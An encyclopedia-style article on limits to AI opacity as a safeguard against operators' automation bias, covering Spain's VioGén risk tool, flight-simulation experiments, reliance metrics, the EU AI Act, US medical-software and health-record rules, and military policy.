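# Limits on AI opacity as a safeguard against automation bias and over-reliance

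## Opacity, automation bias and reliance

In artificial intelligence (AI), opacity is the degree to which a given person cannot know how a system gets from its inputs to its outputs. An opacity limit is a rule or design requirement that caps how opaque a system may be to its operators, the people who use or oversee its output at work. One common reason for such limits is automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated system's output. The European Union's AI Act mentions this bias by name (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). Proponents hope that an operator who can see why a system produced an output will notice when the reasons are bad.

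A police case from Madrid shows the situation these limits are meant for. In 2022 an officer assessed the danger Lobna Hemid faced from her husband by filling in a form of 35 yes-or-no items, on matters such as weapons and money trouble. The form was scored by VioGén, the program Spanish police use to assess the risk of repeated domestic violence, and the result was "low risk". According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), the police accepted the score and Hemid went home with no further protection. Her husband spent that night in custody and was released the next day. Seven weeks later he stabbed her to death and killed himself.

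The officer had entered all 35 answers and so knew them, but that is different from knowing how the algorithm turns them into one level of risk. Officers may raise the level by hand, but they followed the algorithm 95% of the time, according to a report by the auditing group Eticas cited in The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022). Eticas had only limited data on the system, and its head, Gemma Galdon, asked the Spanish interior ministry for more transparency. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, which covers a second death, gives the same 95% figure from a 2014 study.

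That figure does not prove that officers had stopped thinking, because accepting nearly all the scores would be sensible if nearly all of them were right. Even a killing after a low score does not by itself show that the score was wrong, since low risk is not zero risk. The narrower questions are how often officers accepted a score that was wrong, and whether showing them more of its basis would have stopped them.

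### Opaque to whom

*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) defines a system as opaque to a person to the extent that the person is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes, so the same system can be opaque to one person and clear to another. A factor causally explains an outcome if changing that factor, while leaving the other causes alone, goes along with a change in the outcome or its probability. Suppose that a "yes" to the weapon question would have moved Hemid from low to medium risk. An officer who knew this would have grasped part of the explanation without reading any code, whereas knowing only the final risk level would have explained nothing. More information does not always reduce opacity, because an explanation that lists every cause can, as Vaassen notes, confuse people and leave them with no better grasp than before.

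Vaassen and later writers draw on a 2016 paper by Jenna Burrell to explain where opacity comes from. An institution may keep a system's workings secret, or never tell anyone that it uses the system. The workings may also be open to inspection, but the person lacks the technical skill to read them. Finally, the scale and form of a machine-learned model can make it hard even for experts to understand, because training sets its internal weights from data and nobody writes them down as rules. Disclosure ends secrecy and teaching helps with skill, but neither helps much when an operator faces a large neural network.

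Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, draw a different distinction, between opacity in practice and opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice when a person could understand it but lacks the training or the time. For example, a competent engineer may have too many weights and connections to check, or developers may retrain the model before the engineer finishes reviewing it. A system is opaque in principle when no human, including its developers, can understand it. The underlying mathematics may be unknown, the layers may have no meaning that people can identify, or the system may have rewritten its own program while running. They think that virtually every system trained by machine learning on large datasets is opaque in both ways.

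The line between opacity in practice and opacity in principle can move, because someone may later work out mathematics that nobody knows today. The distinction still matters to rule-makers. They can reduce opacity in practice by requiring disclosure, staff training or more time for review. When a model is opaque in principle, they can only require a different kind of model or accept an outside account of the model in place of an understanding of it.

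A standing objection to demands for less opaque AI, which Vaassen reports from Zerilli and colleagues, is that people are opaque too. We don't require judges to explain their decisions at the level of neurons. Alex London makes a similar point about medicine, where doctors use treatments whose mechanisms no one fully understands. This has some force as an argument about what people are owed, but it doesn't address whether seeing more of how a system works helps operators catch mistakes.

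### Documentation, explanations and models that a person can follow

People who ask for "transparency" may want quite different things. Documentation describes a system as a whole, including its purpose, the data that went into it, how often it errs and on which kinds of case. A police force can learn from it that a tool does badly on some group of victims, but it doesn't explain to an officer why the tool rated a particular woman as low risk.

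An explanation of a single output is information displayed with it that is meant to show why the system produced it, such as the few answers that lowered a score.

An inherently interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow its actual computation. For example, a checklist might add two points for a weapon and one for an earlier threat, with "high risk" starting at six. The operator can redo the sum by hand and see which answer would have changed the result. Wood and Rebera count symbolic systems as generally transparent, along with some small machine-learned models.

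When nobody can follow a model's computation, explanations of its output have to be post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces them, for example by varying the inputs and recording which changes affect the output. These explanations vary in faithfulness, the degree to which they describe what actually produced the output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points to work by Morrison and colleagues on cases where a correct prediction comes with an incorrect explanation, or the reverse. An operator may reject a right answer because its explanation is poor, or accept a wrong answer because its explanation is persuasive.

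Post hoc explanations can still be useful. On Vaassen's account, a person can understand that a volume switch controls the volume without knowing the circuit. By the same reasoning, a post hoc explanation can reduce a model's opacity so long as the dependencies it reports are real. But even an interpretable model can lead to bad decisions, just as a checklist can be legible and wrong because it leaves out the one question that mattered. To detect such errors, the operator needs verification, which means checking the output against evidence independent of the system.

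### Automation bias

The psychology of automation bias predates current AI and developed largely around aircraft cockpits. Its basic vocabulary comes from the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who divided the errors that come with automated aids into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person follows an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, a person fails to notice a problem because the aid failed to detect it. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey treated both automation bias and complacency, the slackening of an operator's monitoring, as problems of attention. A 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues, which Laux and Ruschemeier cite for their definition, applied the idea to medicine.

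Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes an experiment that shows both errors. Eighty students did a simulated flight task in which they kept a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half also had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong directive on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

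Of the six events that the aid failed to flag, students using it missed 2.44 on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong directives, although the correct reading was on the same screen, and only one participant followed none of them. They made these errors even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% on average when it was 94%.

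The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. By subtraction, the aid led to about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, also compared people with and without an aid in a simulated flight task, and reported that the unaided participants outperformed those with a very but not perfectly reliable aid. The report to NASA has the same result for the events on which the aid failed but the opposite result for the total, so whether the aid appears to help depends on which events one counts.

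The students' gauges gave them everything they needed to catch the error, and they knew the gauges were perfectly reliable, but they mostly didn't use them. This complicates the case for opacity limits, because it shows that giving operators the relevant facts is not enough to make them check those facts. The experiment does not show that explanations fail, since a gauge reading is not an explanation of the aid's advice.

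Explanations of single outputs can mostly help with commission errors rather than omission errors, because when an aid misses a problem and gives no alert, there is no output to explain. For omission errors, documentation might warn the operator about the kinds of event the aid tends to miss.

Alberdi (2009) argues that the term "over-reliance" may reflect misunderstandings of why people make these errors, and that the favoured remedies, training and changes of procedure, miss some of the causes. A second experiment in Skitka's report partly supports this. Telling students that they must verify every directive did not significantly reduce errors of commission or omission, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each message. Teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but not errors of omission.

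### Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour

Much of the research on explanations has measured whether people trust a system, which is different from whether they act on its output. Researchers can measure trust, an attitude, with a questionnaire, but they have to observe reliance, which is behaviour. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) warns that work on explainable AI ("XAI") risks confusing the two, which do sometimes differ. For example, an operator may have to use a system he distrusts, or may like one because it tends to agree with him. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments, found that self-reports and behaviour disagreed in several studies, and that self-reported trust was the measure researchers used most. A finding that explanations raise trust is therefore weak evidence that they protect against wrong outputs, and may even point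 to a greater risk of over-reliance.

Measuring reliance behaviour requires two rates. Over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs that the operator accepts. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) uses the term this way. Under-reliance is the share of right outputs that the operator rejects. Appropriate reliance means accepting the right outputs and rejecting the wrong ones.

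Some researchers define over-reliance more narrowly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases in which a person starts with the right answer, receives wrong advice and switches. This restriction makes sense because if a person's first judgment already matches the advice, nobody can infer reliance from the final decision. The officer in Madrid might have judged the risk to be low without the software. To separate agreement from influence, an experimenter has to record a first decision before revealing the advice, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use such a procedure. This makes the experiment less realistic, since an operator at work often sees the output before forming any view, and committing to an answer first may itself change how people treat the advice.

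### Why accuracy cannot show whether the safeguard works

Of those 22 studies, 16 report team accuracy, which is the accuracy of the final decisions the operator makes with the system. This measure can fail to show what an opacity limit is meant to change, as the following invented figures illustrate.

A system gives yes-or-no advice in 100 cases and is right in 80. Because there are only two answers, rejecting the system's advice leads to a correct decision if the advice was wrong and an incorrect one if it was right. The operator works first without explanations and then with them.

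| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, of 80 | 76 | 79 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 20 | 14 | 17 |
| Correct final decisions, of 100 | 76 + 6 = 82 | 79 + 3 = 82 |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 1.25% |
| Over-reliance | 70% | 85% |

Accuracy is 82% with and without the explanations, so that row alone doesn't show their effect. The explanations made the operator more likely to accept outputs, whether right or wrong. Over-reliance rose from 70% to 85%, so the operator caught fewer of the wrong outputs.

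The arithmetic holds in general for yes-or-no decisions. Write *p* for the share of outputs that are right, *U* for under-reliance and *O* for over-reliance. Then

accuracy = *p*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *O*).

With *p* at 0.8, a fall of one percentage point in under-reliance cancels a rise of four points in over-reliance. With *p* at 0.95, it cancels a rise of nineteen points. So the better the system, the less over-reliance affects accuracy. Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, even though leaving a woman in danger without protection and giving protection to one who didn't need it are not equally serious.

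Accuracy can rise even when the safeguard fails. An operator who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones and accepts 90% of them at random has an expected accuracy of 74%. If explanations only make this operator more willing to accept outputs, raising acceptance to 96%, expected accuracy rises to 77.6%, although the operator is no better at spotting errors. Schoeffer makes this argument formally in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, and adds that two interventions can raise accuracy by the same amount while one makes people follow the advice more and the other less.

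The acceptance rate alone is no better a guide. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that the same acceptance rate is compatible with a range of accuracies. In the invented example, an operator who accepts 90 of 100 outputs could be right anywhere from 70% of the time, if all ten rejected outputs were correct, to 90%, if all ten were wrong. The 95% acceptance rate for VioGén therefore does not show how accurate the resulting decisions were.

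Both rates, however, require someone to know which outputs were wrong. An experimenter knows because they chose the cases. Outside the laboratory it is often hard to tell, and Laux and Ruschemeier expect that for many decisions under human oversight, identifying the true outcome will be difficult, if not impossible. If an officer raises a woman's risk level, the police protect her and no attack follows, the change may have been unnecessary or may have saved her life.

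## What laws and guidance require operators to be able to see

Lawmakers and agencies regulate what suppliers of opaque AI must disclose or make understandable, and they trust that better decisions will follow. None of the main rules limits how often operators may accept wrong outputs. The rules differ in what must be visible and to whom, and only some of their drafters gave over-reliance as a reason.

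### The EU AI Act and the interpretation of outputs

The main duties on opacity in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, cover only "high-risk" systems. Laux and Ruschemeier describe two ways a system can fall into that class. It is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device. It is also high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The European Commission has estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, postponed both dates.

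Annex III also covers police tools that estimate a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, as VioGén does. A tool like VioGén would therefore be high-risk if it met the Act's definition of an AI system, which excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Under the Act, the developer of such a tool is the provider, and the police force whose officers use it is the deployer.

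The Act's recitals give reasons for its rules and do not bind anyone. Recital 72 attributes the transparency duties to concerns about the opacity and complexity of some AI systems, and does not mention over-reliance. Under this recital, deployers should be able to understand how a system works and what its strengths and limits are, so that they can meet their own obligations.

Article 13 contains the binding duty. Providers must make a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". They must also supply instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, which reproduces the text as amended to 27 July 2026, the instructions must cover at least:

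- the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could lower that accuracy;
- known or foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse;
- "when appropriate", how well the system performs on particular groups of people, and details of its input and training data;
- "where applicable", the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output;
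- "where applicable", information that helps deployers interpret the output;
- the measures for human oversight, including any technical aids to interpretation.

Article 13 doesn't require an explanation of every output, though people often cite it as if it did. Under its item on explanation, the provider must describe whatever explanatory features the system has, and "where applicable" suggests that a provider whose system has none may have nothing to describe. Most of the list covers documentation about the system as a whole.

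The main duty also concerns interpreting an output, which is different from explaining it. Suppose the instructions told a police force that 2 in every 100 women rated "low risk" are attacked again within six months. An officer who knew this could interpret a low rating correctly without knowing why a particular woman received it.

Article 13 can still require explanations. The words "where applicable" qualify items in the instructions, but not the design duty itself. If nobody can use a system's score sensibly without knowing what drove it, a regulator could argue that an unexplained score breaks that duty. The required "type and degree" of transparency therefore varies with the system, and the Act does not ban models that are opaque in principle.

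Article 86 of the Act gives an express right to an explanation to the person affected by a decision. She can ask the deployer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This may help her contest the decision, but it comes too late to stop an officer from accepting a wrong score.

### Automation bias in Article 14

Article 14, on human oversight, is the provision that deals directly with the operator. A provider must supply the system so that the people assigned to oversee it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, decide to disregard that output, and "remain aware" of automation bias. This duty extends only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

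As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, automation bias is the only psychological bias named in the EU AI Act, and no earlier EU law explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. They found little in the legislative history to explain the choice. The term was already in the Commission's draft of April 2021. The European Parliament had warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgment, referred to experiments, and called for training and safety by design. None of this appears in the final recitals, so the Act does not explain how awareness of automation bias is supposed to reduce mistakes.

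Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will read the duty as a requirement to put a warning in the manual. They reject that reading because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, which they take to mean that the measures must work. A warning might not work, since training reduced errors of commission among the students Skitka studied, but instructions to verify did not reduce them significantly. Raising awareness may therefore help if it amounts to training, but the Act's wording does not distinguish training from a notice.

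The duty also falls on providers, who control only some of the causes of automation bias. The psychological literature that Laux and Ruschemeier draw on links the bias to an operator's tiredness, conscientiousness, training, accountability and workload, the complexity of the task, and the way an interface presents information. A software company designs the interface and writes the instructions, but the police force decides how many cases an officer must handle in a shift.

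Deployers have their own duty under Article 26(2) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 26(2) does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read it together with Article 14, so that deployers would have to address the causes of automation bias they control. This reading seems sensible, but no court has ruled on it because the duties don't apply before December 2027.

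A breach can bring a substantial fine, but enforcement would still be difficult because awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest treating the occurrence of automation bias as evidence that the provider or deployer failed. But a single case will rarely establish bias, since an officer who accepts a wrong "low risk" score may have weighed the evidence carefully and made an honest mistake. Showing bias would require many decisions or an experiment that recreates the working conditions, and they expect such experiments to be too expensive and slow. They think expert testimony is the only workable option for now. A psychologist could examine what the operators had learned about automation bias, or check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention.

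Even experts may be unable to say which decisions were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from Langer and colleagues about software that selects candidates for job interviews. The provider promises that the selection rate for a minority group will be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. From ten women and ten men, the software picks three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the output fails the provider's standard. But selecting one more woman would have met it, and an employer might reasonably judge the shortlist fair. EU non-discrimination law relies more on context than on such statistics. Whether a recruiter who approved the list relied too much on the software therefore depends on whose standard of fairness applies.

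Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the Act warns operators about relying too much on a system's outputs, but not about wrongly rejecting them. A cautious provider might design its system to encourage operators to reject outputs. This would reduce the provider's legal exposure, but it would harm the deployer and the people affected whenever a rejected output was right. That harm can be large when a system is nearly always right. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted it to keep humans in charge of decisions.

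Article 14 may not apply to some systems whose operators need it. Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide by its own assessment that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk. One ground is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. But a tool meant only to support a decision may end up determining it because of automation bias.

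Laux and Ruschemeier want harmonised standards, the technical specifications that help providers comply with the Act, to supply the missing detail. The Commission requested such standards in May 2023. In 2025, Laux and Ruschemeier noted that none on raising awareness had appeared, and proposed that future standards refer to current research on automation bias. Their "gold standard" would be to test a particular oversight arrangement experimentally, though they doubt that lawmakers would impose this cost on every high-risk system.

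Under an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the degree of reliance on automation itself has legal consequences. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. In *SCHUFA*, a case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the final decision depended decisively on the score, even if a person could decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with the AI Act's oversight duties, make its staff aware of automation bias, and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

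### The fourth criterion for US medical software

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes certain software for clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. The exclusion is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains its interpretation of the provision in guidance, most recently in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued in final form that January.

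A program that reads a patient's record and suggests antibiotics must meet four criteria to fall outside the definition. It must not process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor. It must work with medical information, such as the patient's record or clinical guidelines. It must support or advise a health care professional, not a patient. Finally, it must enable that professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

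The fourth criterion comes closer than anything in Article 13 to linking opacity to reliance. It requires the maker to intend that clinicians be able to review the basis of a recommendation, but it doesn't require clinicians to do so. A program could meet the criterion even if every doctor in a hospital clicked "accept" without reading further, much as Skitka's students mostly ignored their gauges.

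To "rely primarily" on a program also differs from over-relying on it. A doctor who relies primarily on a program that is always right never accepts a wrong output, while a doctor who gives a fallible program little weight may still accept wrong outputs that match her own mistakes. The statute seeks to preserve the doctor's own judgment, which will reduce over-reliance only if she can recognize the program's errors.

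Since the 2022 edition of its guidance, the FDA has recommended that the software or its labelling state the intended use, users and patients. The software or labelling should also identify the required input data and describe in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm and on what data. With each recommendation, the program should show the relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unusual data. The antibiotic program, for example, might note that the record contains no recent kidney test. Only this information about the patient's data concerns the individual output, and a maker could provide it without revealing how a neural network weighed the facts. Guidance does not bind companies as the statute does, but a company that departs from it risks disagreement with the agency over whether its product is a device.

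In its 2022 guidance, the FDA reasoned that automation bias is more likely when software gives one specific answer instead of a list of options, and that it increases in urgent situations, when users have no time to consider other information. Software for time-critical decisions therefore does not qualify for the exemption. An alarm that warns of a stroke still counts as a device, no matter how good its explanation is, because a doctor who has to act at once cannot review the explanation.

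The January 2026 guidance kept the exclusion of time-critical tasks, but the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Under the earlier policy, a maker might have had to add options that no competent doctor would choose. By the FDA's own earlier reasoning, though, a single recommendation is the form of output most likely to produce automation bias, so the clinician's review of the basis for it becomes more important.

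Software that fails the fourth criterion still counts as a device, so the ordinary device rules apply. For many products, these rules require the maker to present evidence to the FDA before selling it. A company can therefore sell an opaque model if it convinces the agency that the model is safe and effective. In effect, the law lets the company choose between letting clinicians check individual recommendations and having the regulator check the product. Those who think validation can replace explanation would say that patients lose nothing under the second option.

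### The rise and repeal of the model card

Another US rule required disclosure from makers of electronic health-record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, runs a voluntary certification program for such software, but Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, pays providers less if they do not use certified records. According to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*, certified products supported care at more than 96% of hospitals.

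From January 2025, the HTI-1 rule required certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a readmission risk score, to have what became known as a "model card". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes the card's 31 items of information, which ONC called source attributes. They covered who built and paid for the tool, its purpose and intended patients, known risks, training data, test results and monitoring plans. A letter from the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the card to a nutrition label. Like such a label, the card described the product but did not explain individual predictions.

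According to Healthcare Finance News, the rule was meant to give clinical users a consistent set of information for judging an algorithm's fairness, appropriateness, validity, effectiveness and safety. Reducing over-reliance was not among the reasons reported, though an operator who knew that a score performed poorly on dialysis patients, for example, might well rely on it less for them.

The required information was also meant for people other than clinicians. Under the certification text in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), the software had to let "a limited set of identified users" activate decision-support tools. *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from the health-technology association HIMSS, adds that a limited pool of users could write and revise the source attributes, and that developers had to publish information about how they managed risks. Activating tools, editing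 source attributes and reading about risk management are jobs more for a hospital's informatics or safety staff than for a doctor seeing patients.

On 29 December 2025, less than a year after the duty began, ONC proposed removing it as part of a wider deregulation called HTI-5. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, a law firm's summary, reports that the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the whole proposal, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The American Hospital Association, whose members use the software, asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements unchanged. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters opposed removing the model card.

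ONC's final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes 14 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34, but it still removes the model card requirements. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, the rule deletes the duties to support source attributes, to let users see and modify them, and to manage the risks of predictive tools. These deletions take effect on 28 December 2026. Simpler tools built on clinical evidence also lose their source attributes but keep a function for collecting users' feedback.

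ONC cited reports from developers that most clinical users did not engage with the cards. Nonalgorithmic adds that the agency considered compliance a burden on investment and thought that safety was a matter for the FDA and for nondiscrimination rules. If clinicians rarely open a card, it can hardly change which outputs they accept at the bedside, so the reports are evidence against the card as a safeguard there. But they came from the companies that bore the cost of the requirement, and they do not measure whether users who read a card accepted fewer wrong outputs, or whether a hospital committee ever rejected or restricted a tool because of one. Some commenters said that the cards' real readers were the teams that buy and govern software.

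ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), presents the changes as a way to reduce burdens and free developers' time. The health department estimates that the whole rule will save $1.55 billion, a figure that does not isolate the cost of the cards. Developers may still supply the cards, and hospitals can require them by contract. Commenters cited in Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) warned that capabilities ONC no longer requires could return as premium features. The agency replied that customers probably already pay for these capabilities and would now be able to see the price.

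Nonalgorithmic concludes that, for many decision-support tools outside FDA device review, the nondiscrimination rule now sets the only federal minimum requirements. That overstates the change for tools that avoid device review through section 520(o)(1)(E), because their makers must still let clinicians review the basis of each recommendation. The conclusion better fits tools that are not devices for other reasons, such as a program that predicts missed appointments.

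### Military policy on autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 (January 2023) governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, get feedback on the system's status and know how to switch its functions on and off, so that they can make informed decisions about targets. For weapons that use AI, the directive also calls for technologies and data sources that can be audited and explained by "relevant personnel", who may include engineers and testers as well as operators. The directive's wider aim is to reduce failures that could lead to unintended attacks. Over-reliance could cause such failures, but the directive does not give automation bias as its reason for these requirements.

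In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The recommendation is not law, and it reflects a concern that such weapons would strike civilians and soldiers indiscriminately. Because the test applies to a weapon's effects, a commander might satisfy it by knowing reliably what the weapon will hit and in what conditions, while knowing little about the computation inside it.

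The Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention after someone activates it. The operator of such a weapon has no recommendation to accept or reject at the moment of attack. Any over-reliance happens earlier, when a commander decides to activate the weapon in a particular place. Documentation of where the weapon tends to fail could affect that decision, but explanations of individual target choices would come too late. When a semi-autonomous system proposes targets to a person, the problem is closer to that of the police officer or the doctor. The philosopher Nathan Wood objects to the general demand for explainable military AI because he thinks explainability mainly helps designers and troubleshooters.

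| Rule | What must be visible | To whom | Is over-reliance a stated reason? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Enough to interpret outputs and use them appropriately; instructions on accuracy, limits and risks | The deployer | No; recital 72 refers to opacity and complexity | Binding from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4) | Capacities and limits, how to interpret outputs, the possibility of automation bias | The people who oversee the system | Yes, by name | Binding from the same dates |
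| US section 520(o)(1)(E), fourth criterion | The basis of each recommendation | Health care professionals | Yes; the statute refers to relying "primarily" and FDA guidance to automation bias | Condition for avoiding device regulation |
| US HTI-1 model card | 31 facts about a predictive tool | Users of certified health records | No; fairness, validity, effectiveness and safety | In force from January 2025; HTI-5 removes it on 28 December 2026 |
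| US Directive 3000.09 | An understandable interface and system status; auditable technology and data | Trained operators; "relevant personnel" | Not by name; informed decisions and fewer unintended attacks | Internal military policy |
| Red Cross position of 2021 | Effects that people can understand, predict and explain | Users of autonomous weapons | No; indiscriminate effects | Recommendation to states |

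## Theory of when less opacity should reduce over-reliance

Lawmakers who want operators to see more of a system's basis seldom spell out how this would lead anyone to reject a wrong output. The reasoning needs four premises:

1. Operators read the explanation.
2. Explanations of wrong outputs differ from explanations of right ones.
3. Operators can detect the difference.
4. Operators act on what they detect, by rejecting the output or looking further.

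Even if the Madrid officer's screen had listed the answers that lowered Lobna Hemid's score the most, an officer with a queue of cases might never have read the list.

The list might also look the same whether the score was right or wrong, for example if the form left out the question that mattered. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, recounts a starker case from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. One heat map marked the points in a photograph of a dog that an image classifier had used as evidence for a Siberian husky. A second map marked the points in the same photograph that it had used as evidence for a transverse flute, and the two maps were very similar.

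People need knowledge to spot a difference where one exists. "No earlier threats" should alarm an officer who has heard the woman describe threats, but it will mean little to one who hasn't. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) adds that people whose intuitions clash with an explanation often find it easier to explain the clash away. An officer who does doubt a score may still let it stand because changing it means arguing with a superior.

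Because the premises form a chain, modest failures compound. If each of the four steps succeeds for 80% of the wrong outputs that reach it, the operator catches only 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of all wrong outputs. Over-reliance can rise if the explanations make the operator more willing to accept the other 59%.

### When checking is worth the effort

Whether operators read an explanation may depend on how much effort that takes. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that over-reliance is a strategic choice, though people may not make it consciously, whereas earlier researchers attributed it to cognitive biases or to explanations raising trust merely by being present. A person can do the task alone, verify the AI's answer, or accept it without checking. Borrowing from behavioural economics, Vasconcelos and colleagues expect people to choose the option that seems to offer the most benefit for the effort.

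A simple formula captures the central trade-off. Checking pays when

(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the accuracy the operator believes the system to have, *d* is the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, *L* is the loss from accepting a wrong output, and *c* is the cost of the check.

Suppose *p* = 0.9, *d* = 0.6 and *L* = 100. The expected gain from checking is 0.1 × 0.6 × 100 = 6, so an operator will skip a check that takes effort equivalent to a loss of 8. An explanation that cuts the effort to 4 makes the check worthwhile, unless it also raises the operator's belief in the system to 0.95, which lowers the gain to 3. The operator stops checking once belief passes about 0.933, so a rise of little more than three percentage points cancels the effect of halving the effort.

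The same arithmetic may explain why many experiments found that explanations made no difference to over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that researchers had mostly used tasks in which checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. Reading an AI's written argument for its answer to a comprehension question is about as much work as reading the passage. Adding up an AI's calorie guesses for each ingredient on a plate is no easier than guessing the total. In the invented figures below, the gain from checking is again 6, and the operator uses whichever available way of checking takes the least effort.

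| Task | Cost of working it out alone | Cost of checking with the explanation | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 | 4 | Checks | Checks |
| Moderate, with a long explanation | 8 | 8 | Accepts unchecked | Accepts unchecked |
| Hard, with a short explanation | 20 | 4 | Accepts unchecked | Checks |

The explanation changes what the operator does only in the last row. Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore predicted that explanations would reduce over-reliance more when tasks were harder and when the explanations were easy to follow. They also predicted that higher pay for correct answers would reduce over-reliance, and they tested these predictions on people solving mazes.

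In practice, the person who bears *c* is often not the person who suffers *L*. A police officer spends the extra half hour, but the woman is in danger if the score is wrong. If the officer feels only a tenth of the loss, the gain in the example drops from 6 to 0.6, and hardly any explanation will be quick enough to be worth reading. Holding officers accountable might make them feel more of the loss, which a clearer display would not do.

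Checking can also lead an operator to overturn a right output. If the operator overturns 5% of the right outputs they check, and each mistake does harm of 100, the expected harm per check is 0.9 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. This reduces the original gain from 6 to 1.5, so even the check whose effort is valued at 4 is no longer worthwhile. An operator can sensibly skip it, even though they will then accept some wrong outputs.

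### How far an explanation should change a belief

An operator who reads an explanation has to decide how much weight to give it. In probability theory, the exact weight is the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing such an explanation when the output is right divided by the chance of seeing it when the output is wrong. Multiplying the prior odds that the output is right by this ratio gives the updated odds.

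Suppose the operator starts with a belief of 0.8 that the output is correct, or odds of 4 to 1. An explanation with a likelihood ratio of 1 should not change this belief, however well written it is, because it appears as often with wrong outputs as with correct ones. A ratio of 3 raises the odds to 12 to 1, a belief of about 0.92.

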